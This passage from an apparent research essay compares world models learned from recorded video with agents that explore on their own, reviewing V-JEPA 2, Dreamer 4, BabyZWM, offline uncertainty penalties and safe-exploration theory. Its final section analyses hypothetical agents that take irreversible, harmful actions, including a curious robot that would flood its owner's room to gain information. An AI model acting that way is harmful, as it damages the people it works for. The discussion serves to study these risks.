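The first stage used more than a million hours of video, and Assran and colleagues sampled some sources more heavily than others. General YouTube video made up most of the hours but only about 19% of the training samples. Kinetics, a set of human-action clips totaling just 614 hours, supplied the same share of samples. Tutorial videos made up about 8% of the hours but 32% of the samples. The researchers also filtered the general YouTube video, keeping scenes that resembled existing datasets of human activity, including one filmed in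 kitchens. The model therefore learned from an unusually large amount of footage of people doing things on purpose, often to show others how.

This filtering raised the model's average score on six recognition tests by 1.4 points. Three of the datasets that guided the filter were also among the six tests, though the researchers excluded the test videos. Part of the gain may come from choosing footage that resembled the tests.

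The second stage used less than 62 hours of recordings from Droid, a dataset of people controlling robot arms remotely. Assran and colleagues ignored the task and success labels and kept failed attempts, which makes the data less one-sided than the successful demonstrations that Yin and colleagues warn about. The operators' habits still mattered, because large movements were unusual in the recordings and the researchers therefore limited each planned movement to about 13 centimetres.

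The robot worked in two laboratories that were not in the training data. It could move its gripper to within 4 centimetres of the position shown in a goal image. To pick up an object and place it elsewhere, it needed three images, showing the object in the gripper, near its destination and in place. The system switched between images after a fixed number of steps, so the person who supplied them had to break the task into parts beforehand.

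In *AD-WM*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2026) build on V-JEPA 2. They point out that a model can predict well by almost copying the current embedding, because very little changes from one moment to the next. But if it predicts nearly the same result for every action, the planner has no basis for choosing between actions. They trained the predictor to estimate only the change, and added a loss that requires another network to recover the action from the predicted result. With the V-JEPA 2 encoder and comparable training on Droid, success at picking up and placing objects on their robot rose from 42.2% to 71.1%. They added no reward and collected no new training data in their own laboratory, so the improvement came from making better use of logged data.

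### Dreamer 4, Genie 3 and a return to curiosity

Dreamer 4, from Google DeepMind, combines a world model with a policy. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) report that it was the first agent to learn to obtain diamonds in Minecraft purely from recordings, without playing the real game during training. Obtaining diamonds can take more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

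The world model first learns to predict video, using action labels where they are available and a placeholder where they are not. Only a small part of the video needs these labels. Next, the researchers give the network a task, and it learns to predict the actions and rewards in the recordings. Finally, the policy trains inside the world model, starting each imagined attempt from a recorded situation and learning to increase the reward that the model predicts.

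Dreamer 4 isn't reward-free in its later stages, but its reward is for the task, not for exploration, and the policy practises only inside the world model. As in Video PreTraining, a penalty keeps the policy close to the one that imitated the recordings. The people who played the game therefore influence where the policy starts practising and how far it moves from their habits.

An earlier version, Dreamer 3, learned to find diamonds from its own play, without human data, according to *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023). Every agent trained on the game succeeded within 100 million steps. Dreamer 3 had a task reward, so these results don't show what an agent would find from curiosity alone.

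Genie 3 also generates playable worlds. Hafner and colleagues say it can produce varied scenes and simple interactions after training on diverse real and game video. In their 2025 assessment, such models still struggled with the precise physics of objects, which limited their use for training agents, and often needed many processors to run one scene in real time.

Some researchers now add an exploration drive after passive learning. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained a model based on Dreamer 4 on recordings, some of them of human play, from 200 simulated tasks. They then had it collect more data where its predictions seemed unreliable. One signal of unreliability is how much the predicted next state varies when the model starts from different random noise, which resembles ensemble disagreement. The system predicts the outcomes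 of several courses of action, scores them by such signals and carries out the highest-scoring one.

The model adapted to unseen environments with as few as 50 real trajectories, and this method worked nearly as well as having people collect the data. Curiosity became useful only when the goal was to learn about places the original recordings did not cover.

### The child behind the camera

Recordings from young children's head cameras are a harder case. The model that learns from them is passive, but the child turned towards some things and away from others, and may have picked up a toy to find out what it did.

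*Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (Aw, Kotar and colleagues, 2026) uses 868 hours of video from 34 children aged about five months to five years. Its model, BabyZWM, receives one full frame and 10% of another from a fraction of a second later, and has to fill in the rest of the second frame. It can learn what objects look like from the full frame, but it must infer how they and the camera moved from the few visible patches. It receives no reward and no record of the child's movements.

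Once the model is trained, the researchers can probe it by changing its input slightly and comparing its predictions. To find the edges of a drawer, they would shift a small patch on its front in the second frame. If the model has learned that parts of an object move together, it predicts that the rest of the drawer moves with the patch and the wall stays still. The model can find objects this way without any object labels.

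BabyZWM was more than 90% accurate at judging which of two points was farther away. It also scored close to 100% in most categories of a short physics test, which included predicting what happens to an object when a hand moves the one supporting it. The released version of V-JEPA 2 also did well on the physics test, but a version trained on the children's footage did not, so the good results depended on the learning method as well as the footage. A BabyZWM model trained on 132 hours of footage from a single child did about as well on most tasks as the one trained on footage from all 34 children.

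A defender of step 3 could claim these results as support. If children look at things they can learn from, the child has already selected the kind of data an exploration drive would select, and the model benefits even though it learns passively. Other drives could also have shaped the footage. For example, the pull towards faces that Byrnes describes in newborns would put more faces in front of the camera.

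Aw and colleagues provide some evidence that the child's choices were not especially valuable. They trained the same kind of model on about 670 hours of Kinetics and on about 7,000 hours of mixed video. BabyZWM achieved most of these models' performance but did not generally beat them. If the child's curiosity had selected unusually good lessons, one might expect the child's footage to produce a better model than a similar amount of internet video.

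But internet video is more varied than the child's footage, and people also chose what to film. The comparison is between a child's choices and those of adults with cameras, so it can't show how well a model learns from footage that nobody chose. A stronger test would use a second camera in the same rooms, turned at random for the same number of hours. If a model learned equally well from both cameras, the child's choice of where to look would probably matter little. The child would still affect the second recording by moving things around, so a complete test would also need footage of the rooms without the child.

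### Predicting a purpose and having one

The table compares these systems by whose choices shaped their data and what each one produces.

| System | Who chose the actions | Who selected the recordings | Where action information came from | Later reward or own experience | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video PreTraining | Minecraft players | Researchers and crowd workers | Paid players' key presses | Both, in a later stage | Policy |
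| Genie | Players of platform games | Researchers | Codes inferred from video | Neither | Predictor |
| V-JEPA 2 | People in videos, then robot operators | Researchers | Robot recordings | Neither | Predictor, used by a planner |
| Dreamer 4 | Minecraft players | Makers of an existing dataset | Recorded actions for some video | Task reward, imagined practice | Predictor and policy |
| BabyZWM | Children | Little selection | Inferred from patches of the next frame | Neither | Predictor |

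A predictor can reflect people's purposes without sharing them. A model that predicts video without the actions averages over people's behaviour, as Zhu notes:

p(o′ | h) = Σₐ π(a | h) p(o′ | h, a).

Here π is the policy of the person in the recording, h is the history and o′ is the next observation. Suppose that when the owner of the robot's room walks up to the drawer with a cup, they open it nine times out of ten. The drawer always opens when the owner pulls it and never opens by itself. A model that learns from the video will predict an open drawer with probability 0.9. If another owner usually leaves cups on the floor and opens the drawer one time in ten, the model will predict 0.1, although the drawer works in the same way.

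A model that also receives the action should predict an open drawer after a pull and a closed one otherwise, whichever owner it learned from. Knowing the actions can therefore help a model separate people's aims from how the world works. The aims then affect the model mainly by shaping what the recordings contain. If neither owner ever slammed the drawer, the model has little basis for predicting what a slam would do.

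V-JEPA 2's first stage shows how well a model can predict purposeful behaviour. With a small classifier added, it set a record on a test of anticipating what people in kitchens would do next. Its recall was 39.7%, counting a prediction as correct if the true action was among its top five guesses. But predicting that a cook will pick up a knife is different from preferring that the cook do so. In the robot system, the goal image supplies the preference. The same predictor can help a planner open a drawer or close it, depending on which image a person provides.

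Dreamer 4 builds this separation into its network. The part that handles the task can use the world model's information, but the world model can't use information about the task. Hafner and colleagues wanted the current task to affect the future only through the agent's actions. Otherwise, the world model might learn that diamonds tend to appear whenever the task is to find them, and predict success whatever the agent did.

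The distinction is harder to draw for Video PreTraining, because its output is a policy, and a policy can copy players' actions without copying their reasons. In the recordings, players did nothing 35% of the time, perhaps because they were waiting for something in the game or fetching a glass of water. Early versions of the imitator had no such reason to pause, yet they were often idle more than 95% of the time, and Baker and colleagues had to remove many of the idle frames from the training data.

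But imitation could also produce something closer to a purpose. Working out what a skilled player is trying to achieve helps predict the player's next move in an unfamiliar place, so a sufficiently good imitator might represent goals and act on them. The Video PreTraining policy made crafting tables at a low rate, which suggests that it did not pursue them reliably, but it may simply have lacked the skill. Researchers could test whether the policy pursues goals by blocking the usual way of getting wood and checking whether it looks for another.

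The same uncertainty applies to curiosity. The policy opened chests in villages, as a curious player would, although nothing in its training rewarded novelty or information. It might have learned only to open chests, or it might have learned to investigate closed containers in general. In the second case, it would have acquired an exploration drive through imitation, even though no such drive guided its training. The closed-box test could help distinguish these possibilities if the boxes looked nothing like chests.

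## What passive data leaves out of a world model

A world model learned from recordings can fail because the recordings don't cover the situation the robot is in. It can also fail in situations that were recorded many times, because the people in them had reasons for acting as they did. The data then shows what happened when people chose to act, which may differ from what the action causes, a problem statisticians call confounding.

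### Coverage and confounding

A drawer that never jams on camera is one example of a coverage gap. *EpicWorldModel* (Feng, Ost and colleagues, 2026) gives another, in which a robot has to find a fridge outside its field of view. If the fridge was on the right in the training data, a model that predicts a single future will predict a fridge when the robot turns right, even if the fridge in this kitchen is on the left.

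Confounding is harder to notice. Suppose the drawer swells on damp days. The owner can feel the damp and usually pulls harder, but the camera doesn't record humidity. Over 200 days, half of them damp, the recordings show the following:

| | Gentle pull | Hard pull |
|---|---|---|
| Dry days | opened 81 of 90 times | opened 10 of 10 times |
| Damp days | opened 2 of 10 times | opened 54 of 90 times |
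| All days | opened 83 of 100 times | opened 64 of 100 times |

A hard pull works better than a gentle one on both dry days (100% against 90%) and damp days (60% against 20%). But a model that can't tell dry days from damp ones learns only the bottom row, where the gentle pull looks better. A robot that relied on this model would pull gently every day and open the drawer 55% of the time, the average of 90% and 20%. If it always pulled hard, it would succeed 80% of the time.

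Recording the owner's actions doesn't solve this problem unless the model's data also includes what the owner was reacting to. More data of the same kind doesn't help either, because the figures of 83% and 64% are correct predictions of what happens when this owner pulls gently or hard. A test on new recordings of the owner would confirm them.

The robot could solve the problem by tossing a coin each morning to decide how hard to pull. The damp would then not affect the choice, and the robot's records would approach the true figures of 55% and 80%. More generally, an agent avoids this kind of confounding if its choices depend only on information that its world model also receives. This requires the agent to choose its own actions, but not to be curious. If passive learning creates a need for an exploration drive, the more likely reason is poor coverage.

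### Where a world model hallucinates

Hansen and Wang use "hallucination" for a prediction that looks plausible but doesn't match what the environment would do. They argue that hallucination is mainly a coverage problem. To test this, they assembled 427 hours of video from 210 simulated tasks, including robot arms, walking bodies and arcade games, with the action recorded at every step. They trained a 350-million-parameter model on 200 of the tasks and set aside the other ten.

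The model compresses each image into a code, predicts the next code from the action, and turns the result back into an image. Hansen and Wang found a different kind of hallucination at each stage:

- In perceptual hallucination, the model misrepresents the image before it predicts anything. Given an unfamiliar maze, it may put the agent and the goal in the right places but draw the walls of a maze from its training data.
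- In action-marginalised hallucination, the model predicts much the same future whatever the action. To detect this, Hansen and Wang shuffled the actions among different examples. If the error rose by less than 10%, they counted the model as ignoring the actions.
- In scene-diverging hallucination, a longer prediction drifts into something impossible, such as a Pong ball that jumps back into play after a point.

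Hansen and Wang also developed three signals that warn of poor predictions without needing labels. The first, re-encoding error, is found by turning the predicted code into an image, encoding that image again and measuring how far the new code is from the old one. The second measures how much the prediction shifts while the model is generating it, and the third measures how much it varies with the random noise the model starts from. After they adjusted for the amount of motion in the scene, each signal had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with how poor the predictions actually were. In the four tasks they mapped, re-encoding error was highest in places the data rarely covered.

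Part of the problem was how Hansen and Wang had sampled the data. The 20 tasks with the most video supplied 26% of the frames, and the 20 with the least supplied 0.7%. When they continued training with every task sampled equally often, all three signals fell and the predictions improved.

This is good evidence that coverage matters, but other results suggest it isn't the whole explanation. Before any further training, the model's encoder reproduced images from the ten new tasks very badly, scoring about 17 decibels (higher is better). The best of four existing encoders, which other developers had trained on far larger datasets, scored 36.6 decibels, also without training on these tasks. Larger passive datasets can therefore fill at least some gaps in perception.

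A model can also learn to ignore actions because of its training objective. A recorded step shows the result of only one action, but a planner has to compare several actions from the same state. Qiu and colleagues tested this on a simulated task in which a robot arm moves a cube, using difficult starts where the gripper wasn't touching the cube. Their changes to the training objective raised the success rate from 3.7% to 52.0% on the same data. Training the model to predict the change between steps, without their additional loss for recovering the action, raised it to 34.7%. Among the models they compared, those with lower prediction error on recorded steps did not reliably succeed more often.

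### Five ways to collect new data

Hansen and Wang then compared ways of filling the gaps. They collected 50 episodes from each of five sources for each of 20 tasks, ten from the original training set and the ten new ones. Depending on the source, the robot did nothing, acted at random, followed a policy already trained for the task, was controlled by a person at a keyboard, or used a curiosity-driven policy with the re-encoding error as its intrinsic reward.

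They fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each source and used each copy to plan actions for the tasks. The table gives the average scores, where 1 is the best possible.

| New data | Ten new tasks | Ten familiar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.276 | 0.256 |
| Idle | 0.163 | 0.316 |
| Random actions | 0.228 | 0.286 |
| Curiosity | 0.325 | 0.332 |
| Expert policy | 0.362 | 0.355 |
| Human play | 0.362 | 0.384 |
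| All five | 0.390 | 0.308 |

Acting at random without a model scored 0.118 on the new tasks, so the model had already learned something useful for them. Idle and random data made its plans worse, although both made its predictions more accurate. Hansen and Wang point out that random action doesn't guarantee broad coverage, and that the tasks involve only a small part of what can happen in each environment.

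The results on the new tasks favour an exploration drive over the simplest alternatives. Curiosity scored 0.097 higher than random action and reached about 90% of the expert score, without a human operator or a policy that could already do the task. This is close to what we would expect from step 3 of the argument.

But data collected by curiosity did no better than data from expert policies or human play, so the robot didn't need a drive of its own if somebody else could collect the data. The expert result is clearer evidence of this, because those policies pursued the task. Hansen and Wang describe the human play as varied and "not task-driven", so the people at the keyboard may have been trying things out of curiosity, in which case the data still came from a human exploration drive.

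The scores also depend on the test, which measures performance on particular tasks and so favors data from experts doing those tasks. When Hansen and Wang instead measured how well the fine-tuned models predicted recordings of the new tasks, the models trained on curiosity data predicted experts better than those trained on random data, but predicted human play slightly worse. The model had already trained on 200 tasks, so the comparison can't show whether an agent starting from nothing needs curiosity.

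The differences are uncertain, too. Each score is an average over ten tasks with three episodes each, so changing one episode from complete failure to complete success would move it by 0.033. The gap between curiosity and the expert policy is 0.037, and the gap between curiosity and random action is equivalent to about three such episodes. The results also differed on the familiar tasks, where idle data beat random data and all five sources together did worse than idle data alone. Curiosity beat random and idle data on both sets of tasks, but the exact order of the sources may be partly noise. Hansen and Wang also say they don't know whether their findings apply to much larger models or to real robots with noisy sensors.

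### The tandem experiments

In 1963, the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein tested whether a learner benefits from controlling its own experience. They linked the movements of two young animals so that both saw the same things but only one controlled where the pair went. Only the animal in control developed adequate vision.

Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained two agents to play Atari games. The active agent played and learned from the results. The passive agent had the same design and trained on the same data in the same order, but its network started from different random weights and it played only in tests. The passive agent generally did much worse. Across 57 games, the two agents disagreed about the best action in more than 75% of states on average.

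Ostrovski and colleagues attribute this mainly to poor coverage combined with the way neural networks generalise. The active agent usually takes the action it rates highest, so the data contains little about the others. If the passive agent's network overrates one of those other actions, nothing in the data corrects the mistake. An active agent that made the same mistake would try the action, get a poor result and lower its estimate.

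In a stricter version, the passive agent began as an exact copy of a trained active agent. The researchers then stopped training the active agent but let it keep playing, and trained the copy on the resulting data. The copy's performance fell rapidly in all but the easiest games.

Several further tests support this explanation. The passive agent did relatively better when the active agent took more random actions, which added data on actions the active agent would otherwise have avoided. Randomness in the game itself made no substantial difference, since it didn't add new actions to the data. Training the passive agent for longer on each batch made it worse. Ostrovski and colleagues then mixed experience from the passive agent's own play into its training data. The gap between the two agents narrowed substantially when this experience made up 10% to 20% of the data, and disappeared at 50%.

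These results strongly support letting an agent learn from its own mistakes, but they support curiosity less strongly, because the active agent succeeded without a novelty bonus. It pursued the game's score and occasionally acted at random.

The agents also learned how valuable each action was, without learning to predict what would happen next, so the results don't apply directly to world models. But a planner that uses a world model can have a similar problem, because it searches for the plan with the best predicted result, and the model may have overestimated that result. If the robot has only recordings to learn from, it can't discover the error by trying the plan.

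### Learning to experiment from recordings

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) are more optimistic about passive learning in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*. They challenge the computer scientist Judea Pearl's claim that a system which only fits observed data can't reason about actions and experiments. They agree that an agent must act to find out how a new system works, but show that it can learn how to investigate from recordings of someone else doing so.

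In the first experiment, five variables, A to E, affected one another differently in each episode. An expert program first set each variable in turn and observed what happened to the others. It then received a goal, such as maximizing E, and used what it had found to choose the best action. The learner only imitated recordings of this program.

Lampinen and colleagues removed every case in which D affected E from the training data, then tested the learner on systems where D had the strongest influence on E. The learner experimented, discovered the link and earned nearly the best possible reward. Its choices matched the expert strategy better than those of four simpler rules, two of which used only correlations. In a follow-up experiment, observation alone was not enough during the test, and the learner had to intervene.

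It also learned to experiment selectively, which resembles instrumental information-seeking. In a version with ten variables, a cue showed which five were relevant, and the expert tested only those. The learner did the same for combinations of variables it had never seen together.

The same approach could help with the swollen drawer. Suppose the recordings show owners who try a gentle pull each morning, then a hard one, and use whichever works for the rest of the day. A robot that learned this routine could find the right pull for an unfamiliar drawer without knowing about the damp. Recordings of owners who already know which pull to use would not teach the robot to experiment.

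Lampinen and colleagues write that "Passive data is not necessarily strictly observational", because the results of an experiment are still experimental results when somebody else reads about them. The training text of language models includes such results, in scientific articles and accounts of people debugging software. A language model with 70 billion parameters, trained only to predict text, learned from four examples a simple experimental strategy for finding out whether colour, shape or texture determined which object was correct. It could apply the strategy when the answer was a property that had never been correct in the examples, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

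The learner in these studies experimented without an intrinsic reward, but its exploration came from the expert program, which the researchers had written to test the variables systematically. The results also come from small systems with few possible experiments. Lampinen and colleagues don't claim that passive learning is as good as active learning, and they expect agents with some active training to develop more robust strategies.

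### Choosing what to record next

Some researchers now let the model's own errors determine what data it receives next. Miao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *OnlineWM*, did this with a world model of 8 billion parameters that generates video in response to actions. Such models often fail on unusual combinations. For example, a model may handle the command to look up badly because people rarely look up while walking. Each round of training has four steps:

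1. Run 32 Minecraft worlds in parallel and, in each one, try eight randomly chosen action sequences from the same starting point.
2. Measure how badly the model predicts each result, and separate the difficulty of the scene from the difficulty of the action.
3. Select one sequence from each world, matching hard scenes with easy actions and easy scenes with hard actions, and continue it to produce a longer recording.
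4. Train the model on the selected recordings, and teach it to distinguish each result from the most similar result of a different action.

The third step guards against a version of the noisy television problem. When Miao and colleagues always selected the hardest sequence, training became unstable.

The method addresses both gaps in passive data. It seeks out cases that the model predicts badly, and it chooses the candidate actions at random so that players' reasons for acting can't confound the results. Comparing different actions from the same starting point is even better than random choice, because everything else is identical. For the swollen drawer, this would mean trying a gentle pull, then returning to the same starting point and trying a hard one, which is possible only in a simulator.

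The main measure was how often the generated video showed the action the model had been given. The original model scored 0.240. Training on randomly collected Minecraft data raised this to 0.356, choosing the data actively raised it to 0.393, and adding the comparison between actions raised it to 0.425. Random data produced about 63% of the total improvement, active selection 20% and the comparison 17%. Part of the first gain probably came from learning Minecraft's visual style, which the original model couldn't produce. Even so, active selection helped but wasn't necessary for learning.

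It is also unclear which part of the system has this drive. The model only predicts video, and a separate program chooses which sequences to continue. That program has an exploration drive in the broad sense, but engineers can remove the program after training without changing the model.

### Uncertainty as penalty and as reward

When an agent can't collect more data, engineers often train it to avoid places where its model is uncertain. *MOPO* (2020) introduced a widely used version of this idea. The agent learns a world model from logged data and trains its policy on imagined experience, with the reward

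r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a).

In this formula, r is the task reward, u is the model's estimated uncertainty about what action a will do in state s, and λ sets the size of the penalty. A curious agent with a task uses the same formula with a plus sign. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), methods of this kind typically estimate u by ensemble disagreement, which Plan2Explore also uses as its reward.

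Suppose the robot has to put a cup somewhere safe. Its model predicts a reward of 0.8 for the familiar drawer, with an uncertainty of 0.05, and a reward of 1 for a shelf it has never used, with an uncertainty of 0.3. If λ is 1, subtracting the uncertainty as a penalty gives the drawer a score of 0.75 and the shelf 0.70, so the robot uses the drawer. Adding it as a bonus instead gives the drawer 0.85 and the shelf 1.30, so the robot tries the shelf.

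Both choices can be sensible. If the robot will learn from the result, trying the shelf either confirms the prediction or corrects it. If its training is over, a wrong prediction won't be corrected, and the robot may repeat the mistake with every cup. The penalty compensates for this lack of correction, which harmed the passive agents in the tandem experiments. *MOPO* proves that, if u reliably indicates the model's errors, the learned policy can do about as well as any policy that stays where u is small.

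The guarantee doesn't cover cases where the best policy requires going somewhere unfamiliar. If the shelf is better, a robot with this penalty may never learn that. The penalty can also make a policy too cautious in familiar situations. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) notes that MOPO often fails to match expert performance even when the logged data includes it.

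More recent methods for robots keep the penalty. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) combines it with a training method that limits how far the policy can change in one update. This is meant to let a robot go slightly beyond the recorded behaviour while avoiding imagined steps where the model's predictions are very uncertain.

The effect of an error in the uncertainty estimate u depends on whether u is subtracted from the reward or added to it. Some versions of MOPO set u to the largest standard deviation that any model in the ensemble predicts, which includes randomness that no amount of data would remove. Subtracting this u makes the robot avoid the random screen in its room, which usually does little harm. If u were added instead, the noisy television problem would return.

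Feng and colleagues reward uncertainty while the robot is doing a task. Their model generates several possible futures for each plan, and the planner gives a bonus to plans whose futures differ. A robot looking for a fridge is then more likely to check the parts of the kitchen it hasn't seen. The method succeeded up to 22% more often than a similar model that predicted only one future. In these tests, the goal was often hidden, so looking in uncertain places helped find it. But the bonus doesn't distinguish a hidden fridge from a screen showing random images, and it doesn't depend on whether the information would help with the task.

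Passive learning may still give an agent values. A robot that acts on a passively learned model may need a rule for unfamiliar situations, and the usual rule penalizes unfamiliar outcomes, so the robot prefers familiar ones. Without a task reward to offset this penalty, the robot would do best to keep facing a familiar wall. Like a curiosity bonus, the penalty can also remain after training.

Engineers can also use both signs at different times. Hansen and Wang propose using their warning signals as a reward for collecting data and to detect unreliable predictions while the model is in use. Engineers then have to decide when the robot should stop approaching what it can't predict and start avoiding it. Switching too late could be dangerous if the robot can do irreversible damage.

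## Safety of self-directed exploration compared with passive learning

An agent that explores on its own can cause damage before it knows what its actions do. If its exploration drive lasts, it can also keep seeking information later in ways that harm other people. A passive learner runs no experiments, so it causes no damage while it learns, but it may start work without knowing which of its actions are dangerous.

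### Trying everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that a sufficiently thorough explorer comes to a bad end in a dangerous world. Their theorem applies to agents with a guarantee called asymptotic optimality. Such an agent lives one unbroken life, with no restarts, and receives a reward between 0 and 1 at every step. It is strongly asymptotically optimal if

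V*(h) − V^π(h) → 0

with probability 1 in every environment that a computer program could simulate. Here h is everything that has happened so far, V^π(h) is the future reward the agent can expect from its own policy π, and V*(h) is the most that any policy could expect from the same point. Later rewards count for less, and a scaling factor keeps both values between 0 and 1.

The guarantee is limited because it compares the agent only with the best policy from its current situation. A robot at the bottom of a lift shaft counts as optimal if no policy could do better from there. A weaker version requires the gap between the agent and the best policy to shrink only on average over time.

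The theorem also needs an assumption about the real environment, which Cohen and colleagues call No Heaven: no way of acting leads to almost perfect rewards forever. Perfect rewards may still turn up now and then. The central step of the proof is a "Try Everything" lemma, which works by contradiction:

1. Suppose the robot presses a button on the wall ten times and never again, although it keeps passing the button.
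2. Imagine a second world that is identical to the real one until the eleventh press, after which every reward is 1 forever. A program could simulate this world, and everything the robot has seen fits it.
3. In the second world the robot sees the same things as in the real one, so it behaves in the same way and never presses again. Pressing would be worth 1, but the robot's own policy stays below that because of the No Heaven assumption. The gap never closes, which breaks the guarantee.
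4. The robot must therefore go on pressing the button forever.

The same reasoning covers any plan that a program could carry out, of any length, from any recognisable situation that keeps coming up.

To finish the proof, suppose that one of these plans would cause some event with a probability of at least ε each time. After n separate attempts, the chance that the event has not happened is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 1%, this bound is 37% after 100 attempts and about 0.004% after 1,000, and it approaches zero as the attempts continue. So every event either happens or becomes inaccessible, meaning that the agent eventually stops getting recognisable opportunities to cause it.

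This applies to flooding the house as much as to breaking a cup. The title refers to the agent's destruction. If that event becomes inaccessible, Cohen and colleagues call the agent incapacitated, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose most of its abilities before it became unable to destroy itself. They point out that mental hospitals regard even a pen as giving people that capacity. For agents with the weaker guarantee, the event either happens or regularly becomes inaccessible.

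The proof depends on the guarantee, not on curiosity, despite the paper's title. Of the three best-known agents with this guarantee, BayesExp and Inq explore by maximising expected information gain, as Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent does. The third uses posterior sampling, which Gwern proposed as a substitute for curiosity. All three try everything, even in a world where the No Heaven assumption is false, so replacing an exploration drive with posterior sampling doesn't remove this danger.

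An agent can avoid the danger of exploring by giving up the guarantee. In one example from Cohen and colleagues, an agent chooses at each step between an action that always gives a reward of 0.5 and one that gives nothing until some unknown step and 1 from then on. There is an even chance that this step never comes. At the start, trying the second action once raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. After a failed attempt at step 100, the chance that the action will ever give a reward is only 1 in 103, and another attempt would lower the expected value to less than 0.46. An agent that maximises expected reward then stops exploring and may miss the higher reward. One of the three authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, although it bothered him that he might be missing a great deal.

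The theorem shows that no exploration rule can both guarantee that an agent eventually performs as well as possible in every computable world and keep it safe in a dangerous one. This doesn't predict that household robots will destroy themselves, because the theorem gives no timescale and no real robot has such a broad guarantee.

### Assuming that mistakes are reversible

Most theories of exploration avoid this problem by assuming that the environment is ergodic. In an ergodic environment, an agent that follows a suitable policy can get from any state to any other with probability 1, so it can recover from every mistake. Restarts have a similar effect, because the environment resets after a simulated car crashes or an agent slips into lava. The methods with the best guarantees for reward-free exploration, including that of Jin and colleagues, also work in episodes that restart.

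Cohen and colleagues argue that assuming every mistake is reversible is a worse simplification than most. An algorithm designed for normally distributed noise usually performs only slightly worse when the noise has another distribution. But an algorithm designed as if every mistake were reversible doesn't account for catastrophes at all, so it may fail catastrophically where they are possible.

Engineers can sometimes set up an environment so that an agent can recover from its mistakes. Cohen and colleagues compare this to raising children. Parents try to arrange things so that a child can break an arm but not a neck, and by the time she leaves home, she should know enough to recognise which unknown things are too dangerous to investigate. A robot could similarly explore a room with the water turned off and nothing valuable in it, but its model would then have no data on what happens when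 the water is on.

Other methods restrict the agent's actions rather than its environment. Some allow only actions that probably let the agent return to its current state, or that probably lead to states similar to ones it has already seen. Others choose actions whose worst plausible outcome is as good as possible. All of these methods rely on the agent's estimate of what an action will do, and that estimate is least reliable where the agent has not explored.

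### Handing exploration to a mentor

The remedy that Cohen and colleagues propose is an agent called Mentee, which lets somebody else do its exploring. At each step, it either hands the choice of action to a mentor, who could be a person, or chooses for itself whatever has the highest expected reward given its beliefs. The probability of handing over is

β = Σₘ Σₖ [1 / (m²(m + 1))] × min{1, (η/m) V(m, k)}.

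V(m, k) is how much Mentee expected, k steps ago, to learn about how the world works and how the mentor behaves from m steps under the mentor's control. The first sum covers every length m, and the second covers each k from 0 to m − 1. The fractions in front add up to 1, so β can't exceed 1. η sets how readily Mentee asks the mentor to take over.

Mentee calculates information gain, as a curious agent does, but uses it only to decide when to ask the mentor, who then chooses what to do. Mentee's exploration therefore never includes actions the mentor wouldn't take.

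If Mentee's planning horizon stays bounded, its probability of asking the mentor falls to zero, and its expected reward eventually at least matches the mentor's. Both results depend on Mentee starting with finite uncertainty. If it kept asking with a probability above some fixed level, it would gain infinite information, which is impossible. Once it has little left to learn from the mentor, it can accurately predict how well the mentor's policy would do, and it would switch to it if its own policy were worse.

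Alternatively, the mentor can veto dangerous actions. Cohen and colleagues consider this better when the mentor can recognise the danger in time, because it interferes less with the agent. But people avoid many dangerous sequences of actions only because they are complicated and unfamiliar. For example, a mentor who has never thought of mixing two cleaning fluids won't do it, but might not object if a robot started to.

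In a test on 10-by-10 grids, each cell had a 20% chance of holding a dispenser, which usually gave a reward of 1 per step, and a 20% chance of holding a trap, which gave a reward of −30 per step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee did better on average than its mentor and all three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed about 7% of its steps to the mentor.

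The test shows that the idea can work, but the conditions were favourable because the mentor knew exactly where the traps were. The test also left out agents that avoid the unknown. The agents initially treated an unknown cell as equally likely to be empty, a wall, a dispenser or a trap, so its expected reward was about −7 per step. An agent that only maximised expected reward would probably have stayed near the start and earned nothing, which would have beaten the three explorers but not Mentee.

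Cohen and colleagues state that Mentee's exploration is as safe as the mentor, but that Mentee can still destroy itself while acting on its own mistaken beliefs.

### One button under three rules

Suppose the robot's room has an unlabeled button. Its world model assigns a 50% probability to the button doing nothing, 40% to it turning on a heater, and 10% to it opening a water valve that nobody can close. The flood would ruin the room and the robot.

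If the rule is to seek information, the robot presses the button. One press would reveal what it does, so the expected information gain is the entropy of the robot's beliefs:

−0.5 log₂ 0.5 − 0.4 log₂ 0.4 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 1.36 bits.

Everything the robot already understands scores 0. The flood would yield the largest reward, 3.3 bits, because the robot thought it the least likely result. The reward would be 1.3 bits for the heater and 1 if nothing happens.

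A robot that plans further ahead may delay pressing the button. If ten unfamiliar levers elsewhere in the room offer 1 bit each, pressing the button first gives an expected 1.36 + 0.9 × 10 = 10.36 bits, because a flood would end the robot's learning. Trying the levers first gives 10 + 1.36 = 11.36 bits. Unless it strongly prefers early information, the robot therefore leaves the button until it has nothing else to learn, and then presses it. It waits only to protect its own future learning and ignores the harm a flood would do to the owner.

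If the rule is to avoid uncertainty, the robot leaves the button alone. A penalty of 1 per bit subtracts 1.36 from the value of pressing and nothing from the value of standing still. The robot never finds the heater, and it would avoid an unlabelled fire alarm for the same reason. The rule also can't protect against uncertainty that the robot doesn't know about. Suppose the robot learned from recordings of 1,000 buttons, all doorbells. Its model might then predict with great confidence that this button rings a bell too. The penalty would be almost zero, and the robot would press the button if its task were to call the owner. An information-seeking robot with the same false confidence would have no reason to press it, since it would expect to learn nothing.

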